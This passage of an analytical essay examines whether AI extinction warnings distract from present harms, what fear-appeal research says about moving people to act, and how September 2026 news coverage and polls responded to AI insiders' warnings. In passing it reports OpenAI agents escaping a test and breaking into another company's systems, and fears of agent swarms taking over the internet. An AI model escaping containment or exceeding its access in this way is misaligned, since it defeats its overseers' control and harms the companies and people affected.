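Later events have weakened the California example. California has since passed one of the incident-reporting laws that Mengesha and colleagues describe, but it covers only a handful of leading developers. It doesn't require a welfare office that uses a faulty algorithm to report anything. The law shows that lawmakers can act on the most advanced systems and leave ordinary ones alone, though it doesn't show that warnings about extinction shaped it.

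The crowding-out argument depends on attention being limited, and Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and money are not always zero-sum. They cite evidence that online searches for AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding. But in a field growing this fast, crowding out could mean slower growth, and steady funding can't show how much those organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

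They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator mainly worried about bias might make developers clean up their training data, which a regulator mainly worried about extinction might consider useless. They call the distraction argument "largely unsupported", which is a fair description of the critics' evidence. They have a weaker case that distraction is rare in practice, because nearly all their own evidence about institutions consists of examples.

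People on both sides of this debate have interests at stake. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Nick Clegg, who criticized talk of extinction and said that current problems deserve full attention, was Meta's president of global affairs at the time. Some critics allege that companies gain from talk of distant catastrophe, but companies can also gain from dismissing it.

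### What extinction headlines do to readers

Researchers can test the step about limited attention by showing people warnings and measuring how their other concerns change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

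Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. A third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

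Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Because some of that many would look true by chance, they also applied a stricter test, and an asterisk marks the results that passed it.

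| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
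| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also went up, although only one passed the stricter test. They should have gone down if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. In the June study, participants in every group rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal to them for impact.

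The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the impact of immediate harms in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). It did not appear in the larger June sample, so it was probably due to chance. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the repeat can't rule out an effect on British readers.

This is good evidence about individual readers, because the samples were large and headlines were assigned at random. But the measures make distraction hard to detect, because participants can give both bias and extinction a high score. The experiments measure concern, while crowding out is mainly about salience, where one issue can rise in the ranking only if another falls. Participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from following months of coverage. And since the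 control group read no headlines, the extinction headlines did not replace any stories about present harms.

Editors, funders and legislators have to choose between AI risks, even though readers can worry about both current and distant ones. An editor who puts an investigative reporter on one story can't use that reporter on another. A foundation that funds research on loss of control can't spend the same money on auditing hiring software, and a committee has a limited number of days for hearings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

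### Worry and attention

The distraction argument resembles an older idea in psychology called the finite pool of worry. In the 1990s, Elke Weber proposed that concern about the environment falls when other worries become more prominent. Research after the 2008 recession supported this, finding that as people worried more about the economy, more of them doubted that climate change was real or serious.

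The Covid-19 pandemic was a harsher test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Lorraine Whitmarsh had done some of the research on the recession, so the team was not setting out to discredit the idea.

The study found almost no sign that Covid-19 had displaced worry about climate change. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change was real rose very slightly. When asked whether climate change or Covid-19 was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% Covid-19.

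People talked less about climate change during the pandemic, even though they did not consider it less important. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* also reports that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to and worry about Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not. Its results support a finite pool of attention but not a finite pool of worry.

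Some evidence points the other way. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of climate tweets from 2019 to 2021, which found that as Covid cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger. The researchers took this as support for Weber's idea. But people who would have posted fearful tweets about climate change may have posted fearful tweets about Covid instead, which would again be a shift in attention.

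These results are hard to apply to AI for two reasons. The British public had heard about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Few people have a settled opinion about benefit algorithms, so concern about them could be easier to displace. On the other hand, extinction and discrimination are both dangers of AI, whereas climate change and a virus are unrelated, so an article about one AI danger may remind readers of the other. The rise of 0.18 in the February experiment is slight evidence of this.

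### The case against the September 2026 coverage

The surge of alarmed coverage in September 2026 included warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Critics who say these warnings distracted people from other AI risks usually talk about the public's fears, where the evidence supports them least. They would have a better case if they talked about attention instead.

On this version of the argument, September's warnings took up the limited time of the few reporters who know enough about AI to investigate it and the few legislators who follow it closely. The time they spend on extinction is unavailable for other risks. The harms most likely to be neglected are those that produce no dramatic event, such as a wrong decision about a benefit or a loan, repeated thousands of times. The Dutch benefits scandal was a harm of this kind, and investigative reporters helped to expose it.

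A survey would not detect this kind of loss. Hoes and Gilardi asked people about harms that somebody had already discovered and named. If a newspaper drops an investigation into an algorithm, people who have never heard of the algorithm can't worry about it, so their ratings don't change, and the families who would have benefited never learn about the investigation.

Attention to extinction may also achieve less than attention to other AI risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk have not kept the public mobilised for long. If they are right, shifting attention from other AI risks to extinction is a poor choice even for people who think extinction is the greater danger.

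One argument against crowding out is that Hawley cited September's extinction warnings in his inquiry into OpenAI, and his 16 questions concerned a break-in that had already happened. In that instance, fear of extinction brought more scrutiny to an actual incident. Reports of everyday harm also continued during the earlier years of extinction talk. Booth notes that incidents such as deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions rose steadily through 2025. A big enough story can also lead editors to assign more reporters to AI, which leaves time for other AI stories.

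That reply works better for some harms than for others. Concern passes easily between extinction scenarios and an escaped agent because the two are similar, but a tax office's risk score doesn't resemble either. Hawley's questions did nothing for people in the position of the Dutch parents. The harms most likely to have lost attention because of September's coverage are therefore those least like the extinction scenario, and their victims often have the least access to the press.

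Researchers could partly check this by counting the stories that the same newspapers ran on welfare algorithms, hiring software and deepfakes before and after September 2026. They would need to use the number of stories rather than their share of coverage, compare it with the earlier trend, and follow it for a couple of years, since investigations take that long. The count would still leave out any investigation that an editor turned down in September.

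## When fear moves people to act

Defenders of alarmed coverage often assume that frightened readers are more likely to act. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about illness, smoking and dangerous driving.

Such warnings are fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to make people act against it. Most also recommend a response. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) quotes a tetanus warning that describes vaccination as the most effective way to prevent the disease. Alarming news stories often describe a danger without recommending a response.

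### Acting on the danger or on the fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the same warning leads one person to act and another to avoid the subject.

Under the model, a person who receives a warning first judges the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). People who find the threat trivial or remote ignore the message. People who find it serious become afraid and consider what they can do. They then judge efficacy, which covers whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

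People act on a danger when they think they can do something useful about it, which Witte called danger control. If they think they can't, they try to reduce their fear instead, which Witte called fear control. Janis and Feshbach had described such reactions in 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. Some people stopped paying attention, some turned on the person giving the warning, and some forgot the message or played down the threat.

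Suppose two smokers read that smoking causes lung cancer. One believes that quitting would cut the risk and feels able to quit, so they try. The other has already failed to quit five times. A more frightening leaflet doesn't make quitting any easier for the second smoker, and the easiest way to feel better is to decide that the figures are exaggerated.

### What a worried reader can do about AI

A report that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems makes the threat sound severe, though readers may not see how it could reach them. Readers who do become afraid can't secure OpenAI's servers, but they can write to a legislator, sign a petition, join a campaign, vote differently or stop paying for a product.

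Most of these things are easy, so self-efficacy is rarely the obstacle. The reader is more likely to doubt that a letter would change anything. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who takes it whatever other people do, but a letter's effect depends on thousands of others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new safety rule would halve the danger from escaped agents, and that 10,000 letters would raise the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points. Together the letters would cut the expected danger by 5%, a large gain for everyone. Each letter would account for only 0.0005%, so its writer would be almost as safe without sending it.

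A reader with those doubts fits Witte's description of someone who will manage the fear. They may skip the next AI story, decide that the experts are exaggerating or make fun of "doomers". But a reader who has weighed the evidence and found it weak may do the same things, so researchers can't tell from a dismissive reaction alone whether it is defensive.

### How much difference fear makes

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The effect size, *d*, shows how far attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

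The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, which means the average person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. Some kinds of message worked better than others.

| Kind of fear appeal | Samples | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
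| Includes no such statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Stresses severity and personal susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Stresses severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |

These results suggest that an alarming AI story is a weak fear appeal. It usually includes no efficacy statement, and it often stresses how bad an outcome would be without explaining how it could affect the reader. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Signing a petition is a one-time action, while following a bill through a legislature for two years takes repeated effort.

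In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). The interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. This is the closest the research comes to comparing an alarmed story with a sober one, though a sober story may be less frightening than a "moderate" fear appeal.

Alarmed coverage also varies in prominence. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with about 1,490 people. Those who saw the most prominent and most threatening security warning reported more fear and stronger intentions to protect themselves than those who saw the least prominent and least threatening one, but they did not feel more vulnerable. This comparison changed threat and prominence together, so it doesn't show how much a bigger headline would add by itself.

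### The dispute over efficacy

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work with or without a statement about efficacy, but work better with one. Two years earlier, in *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a stricter conclusion. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and six studies qualified. A more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of threat was negative but not quite statistically significant. Peters and colleagues advised using threatening messages only after pilot studies had shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

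The same three researchers and two colleagues repeated the criticism in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), which concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals.

The two sides disagree partly because they define success differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so a smoker who came to think worse of smoking but kept smoking could count in a message's favour. Peters and colleagues would have counted that smoker as a failure. Their standard is closer to what matters for risk reduction, but their analysis included only six studies.

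A message that doesn't mention efficacy can still reach people who already know what to do, and Tannenbaum and colleagues could not separate them from people who felt helpless. Bigsby and Albarracín tried to address this by counting messages that cast doubt on efficacy separately from messages that omitted it. They combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, looked only at intentions and behaviour, and found an overall effect of 0.31.

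Fear appeals that told people the recommended response works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the response made no clear difference (0.29 against 0.31). Even messages that cast doubt on the response had a positive effect of 0.23, though only 17 comparisons tested this. Messages that called the response difficult had an effect of 0.09, which chance could explain.

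Taken together, these findings best support the view that frightening people without offering a solution usually achieves little and seldom backfires. That is a weaker effect than Witte's model implies, and better news for journalists than Peters and colleagues feared. The two larger reviews are not fully independent, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one includes more than half of the earlier one's sample. Bigsby and Albarracín also found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, so they could not rule out that self-efficacy matters.

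If response efficacy (the belief that an action will work) is what matters, alarming AI stories may prompt little action, because most readers know how to write to a politician but doubt that it works.

The research is also a poor match for AI in its subject and participants. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, and half of their samples were aged 18 to 22. The effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.52 for those about vaccines, disease and weight, but 0.06, based on 11 comparisons, for those about the environment, where protection also depends on what many people do together.

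### Sharing is easier than acting

A much larger experiment on climate change also found small effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) reports a test of 11 expert-proposed interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The test measured their effects on beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information and work on an effortful task linked to tree planting.

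Different interventions worked for different outcomes. Making climate change feel closer strengthened climate beliefs the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most. Gloomy messages, meant to stir negative emotions, made people more willing to share information. But no intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The effects were largely limited to people who were not climate sceptics.

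Vaccination research has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to seek information and talk about vaccines. The only study that measured behaviour compared a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

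The gap may exist because fear by itself doesn't tell people what to do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a proposal by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues that emotions work mainly as feedback. A driver frightened after overtaking on a dangerous bend connects the fear with that decision and learns not to repeat it. A person frightened by a story about escaped AI agents usually hasn't made a decision that they could change next time.

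An alarming AI story can spread widely without anyone acting on the risk, so share counts are a poor measure of its effect. Sharing still has some value, because the story can reach someone who is able to act. Results from climate research may understate how much fear can move people to act on AI risk, though, because many people have yet to form a firm view of AI.

### Which AI warnings people say would move them

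On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and had to pick the most and least compelling, which stopped them from rating everything highly.

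Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and it came fourth out of six even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who liked it better.

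The forced choice had no control group, so it shows how the messages compare with one another but not whether any of them made people more willing to act than no message would have. The extinction messages came last, but they could all still have made people somewhat more willing to act. The test also measured what people said would move them, and the climate experiment suggests that this can differ a lot from what they do.

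Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message described a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Different extinction messages might have done better too.

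The four researchers have a stake in the subject. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Jai Bhambra works at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had some reason to hope that messages about it would work. But Seismic's earlier survey had already pointed to jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the test supported that strategy.

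### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. They concede that they are applying findings from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death become defensive, reject the message and cling to what they already believe. If so, telling people that AI could kill everyone would make them dismiss the warning.

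Tannenbaum and colleagues tested predictions from the same theory on 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and the predictions failed. Messages that mentioned death had positive effects whether researchers measured the outcome the same day, within two weeks or later. One result leaned toward the theory. When a message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the effect was slightly negative (−0.11) if the message mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. But that comparison used only 24 samples, and chance could explain the difference.

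Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also counts against this explanation. Weapons of mass destruction kill on a huge scale, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Focus group participants talking about children repeatedly raised the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, though thinking about someone else's death is different from thinking about one's own. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public, and explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that familiarity was enough to overcome the fear of death, unfamiliarity may be the real obstacle.

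People tend to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. The bias is well documented, and in Witte's terms it would lower susceptibility, because readers would think a danger that seems far off is unlikely to reach them. But large job losses also depend on AI improving quickly, and jobs was the strongest theme. The message test didn't vary how well people understood growth, so it can't show whether the bias matters here.

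A lack of personal connection is the explanation that best fits the ranking. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and most people have a job or know a child, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation also agrees with the evidence that fear appeals work better when they stress that the audience is at risk, as well as how severe the harm would be.

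Even so, the connection doesn't have to be very personal. Messages about children were the second choice of people without children. People aged 65 and over, many of them retired, responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children. Perhaps people respond to harms they can picture happening to someone they know, which would help explain why a suicide linked to a chatbot can move readers who have never used one.

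The ranking could also reflect whether people think acting would help, which Trippenbach and colleagues do not test. They asked which messages would make people act, but a person who finds extinction frightening may still doubt that a petition could prevent it. In the polls they cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so it seems unlikely that most people reject the warning. Many may accept it and see nothing useful to do. A test could show people the same extinction message with and without evidence that a particular law would help, then count the letters they actually send.

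Job loss raises a different efficacy problem. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with politics. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. This is danger control in Witte's sense, since they respond to the threat with something they believe works. It may protect one worker, but it puts no pressure on AI companies or lawmakers.

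### When the readers are experts

Some readers of alarming AI stories build AI systems and could act on them at work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how such people react to warnings. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 took part, mostly academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts.

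One text, by the leading AI researcher and textbook author Stuart Russell, summarised the fear that advanced AI might not follow human aims. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about powerful technologies. A third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, told a vivid, emotional story about the near future. The last, a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline.

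Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario raised concern no more than the magazine article did. Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, almost three times the average in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review. Many participants also had little room to become more concerned, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

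Field measured beliefs about the threat and did not ask whether the readers would change their work. The same limit applies to Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, in which headlines made ordinary readers slightly more worried about extinction. Neither experiment therefore tested the step in Witte's model where people decide whether to act or look away.

### What a news story can say about efficacy

Campaigners can ask people to sign a petition, but reporters usually avoid recommending political action because it would make them look partisan. They can still report facts that bear on whether a response will work, such as whether a fix exists, who has the power to require it, when that decision is due, and what happened where someone tried it.

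Coverage of the OpenAI incident could have included such facts. Readers who learn that OpenAI's usual safeguards can make its models far less likely to break into other systems can see that a rule about when companies may remove those safeguards could be worth demanding. Similarly, a story about Grok's sexualised images could report that xAI restricted the tool after two countries blocked it. That doesn't prove the blocks caused the change, but readers would learn that governments can act quickly.

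Companies also offer good news that is easy to confuse with efficacy. A company's claim to have fixed a problem makes the threat seem smaller, and readers may conclude that they have nothing left to do. OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but agents escaped again in September. A reporter who had presented the first fixes as the solution would have reassured readers while pressure was still useful.

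An accurate story about the risk of extinction from AI can give readers much less confidence that acting will help. Doctors know that the tetanus vaccine works, but experts disagree about which policies would prevent an AI catastrophe, and some doubt that one is likely. A reporter can describe a proposed law and the arguments for it, but can't promise that it would work. Leaving out the uncertainty might make the story more motivating, but it would mislead readers.

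When a message doesn't mention efficacy, people fall back on their experience and existing beliefs. An alarming story can therefore leave most readers feeling helpless but prompt a legislator, a safety engineer or an experienced campaigner to act, because they already know what to do. Trippenbach and colleagues identified two politically active groups in the five countries they surveyed. One, the "World Guardians", represents about 31 million people who tend to vote, sign petitions and favor more AI regulation. The researchers picked these groups partly because their members were already inclined to act, so the survey doesn't show that a frightening message would make them do more. But these people are the readers most likely to think that sending a letter is worthwhile.

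## What the alarm of September 2026 did to public opinion

In experiments on fear and distraction, researchers show volunteers a few messages and question them straight afterwards. In September 2026, much of the American public heard the same warning for days while pollsters were already conducting surveys. That makes the month the closest thing to a national test of alarmed AI coverage, though a messy one.

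Because the coverage began with a resignation, it mostly concerned a forecast, but it followed a summer of reported incidents. The public had already been hearing for weeks about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and reporters kept citing the break-in to explain why the forecast might be right.

### From a resignation to the evening news

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that his argument was narrower than that phrase. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the commercial pressure around it, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers saw the danger and carried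 on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

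The three posts were national news by Wednesday morning. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". They published them anyway because they thought members of Congress in particular should know what the makers of AI believed. They added that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

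Headlines gave Hubinger's probability estimate without its context. CBS News (2026) ran the story on its website as *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger had also described current risks as low, which Maxwell (2026) reported in the text of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* but not in the headline.

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking AI companies to slow down. He cited the July attack and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. On Monday the NBC programme *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!", and a guest from *The Atlantic* told its host that people should be "extremely worried". On Tuesday the anchor of ABC's evening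 news attributed the 10% estimate to "a former AI researcher", confusing Coxon, who had left Anthropic, with Hubinger, who had made the estimate and still worked there.

These broadcast quotations come from a hostile source, a Fox News column that the Maryland radio station WFMD republished as *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026). The column complained that viewers were getting "forecasts, not facts", which fairly describes how this story differed from the one in July. When agents break into a company, a reporter can ask what they took and who failed to stop them, but nobody can check a personal estimate of the risk of extinction in the same way. The journalists were mostly accurate about what the insiders had said, but they could not show whether the insiders were right.

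### The replies from Washington

In the first week, lawmakers of both parties expressed alarm, as *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Geo News, 2026) reported. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers were asking for new rules.

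凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026) describes how US politicians responded. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, talked on television about legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked the Speaker to call a special session on AI. President Donald Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction.

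Trump then dismissed the alarm in six social media posts on Monday 14 September, which RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) describes. He called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, likened it to climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The same day he repeated the message by telephone to technology executives in Los Angeles.

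ABC's Tuesday broadcast opened with the president rejecting the warnings. From then on, viewers who heard about the danger also heard that the president denied it.

### What the pollsters asked

Poll results arrived within days. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) reported a Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which is strong wording for a poll about whether people think a risk exists. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and wanted to slow the technology down but not stop it.

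A Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted over the four days to 20 September found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). The negative share was up from 36% in August and was the highest since the question was first asked in March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

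These numbers may not show a single rising trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. The table lists them with some earlier results and what each pollster asked. In 2023, YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, but for *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* (2026), it asked about any technology doing so. The June survey is from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

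| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | AI ending the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | February–March 2026 (2,177 people) | A technology ending the human race | 41% concerned |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March 2026 (1,397) | More harm or more good in their daily lives | 55% more harm |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 (3,488) | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
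| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2026 | Impact on society | 36% negative |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 (1,277) | Impact on society | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | More harm or more good in their daily lives | 53% more harm |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% concerned |

Fear of extinction probably did not rise over the three years by nearly as much as the 27-point difference between the first and last rows. "Could potentially threaten human survival" is milder than "ending the human race", so more people can say they are concerned about it. The polling methods also differ, since Quinnipiac telephones people and YouGov surveys an online panel.

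A third YouGov result, from about the same time as Quinnipiac's, found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Even the liberal figure was 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country. The choice of pollster and question made a bigger difference than the September coverage can be shown to have made.

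Support for slowing AI development also depended on the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac polled the same country in the same month but offered four options. In that poll, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, for a total of 77% in favor of slowing or stopping.

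### How much the coverage changed

Most of the concern existed before Coxon resigned. In June, a majority of adults were already more concerned than excited about AI, including, for the first time, a majority of those under 30 (55%). Android Central covered an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults under the headline *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*.

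Pew Research Center published an analysis of its June survey by party on 16 September, at the height of the coverage, so readers that week could have mistaken the findings for a reaction to the news.

The same caution applies to the best overview of American opinion on AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruit people at random, leaving out panels that anyone can join. All five found more negative views than positive ones. But four were complete by mid-July, and only the Ipsos survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, from 9 to 13 October, came after the alarm. In that survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", with no earlier result for comparison. Roser's comparison is good evidence that Americans dislike where AI is going, but it can't show how much the September alarm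 added to that dislike. The long-term trend it includes is steeper than any change visible in the autumn. Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026.

To isolate the effect of the coverage, a pollster has to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Two polls in the table come close to doing this.

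The Reuters/Ipsos question rose by three points in a month. Its margin of error is three points either way for a single poll. The margin for the difference between two polls is larger, because both can be off. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the real change was probably somewhere between a fall of one point and a rise of seven. The poll can't establish that opinion moved at all. It does make a jump of ten points or more very unlikely, which is worth knowing after two weeks in which extinction led the news.

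In the poll, about 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. If the three-point rise was real and came entirely from those people, about four in every hundred of them changed their answer.

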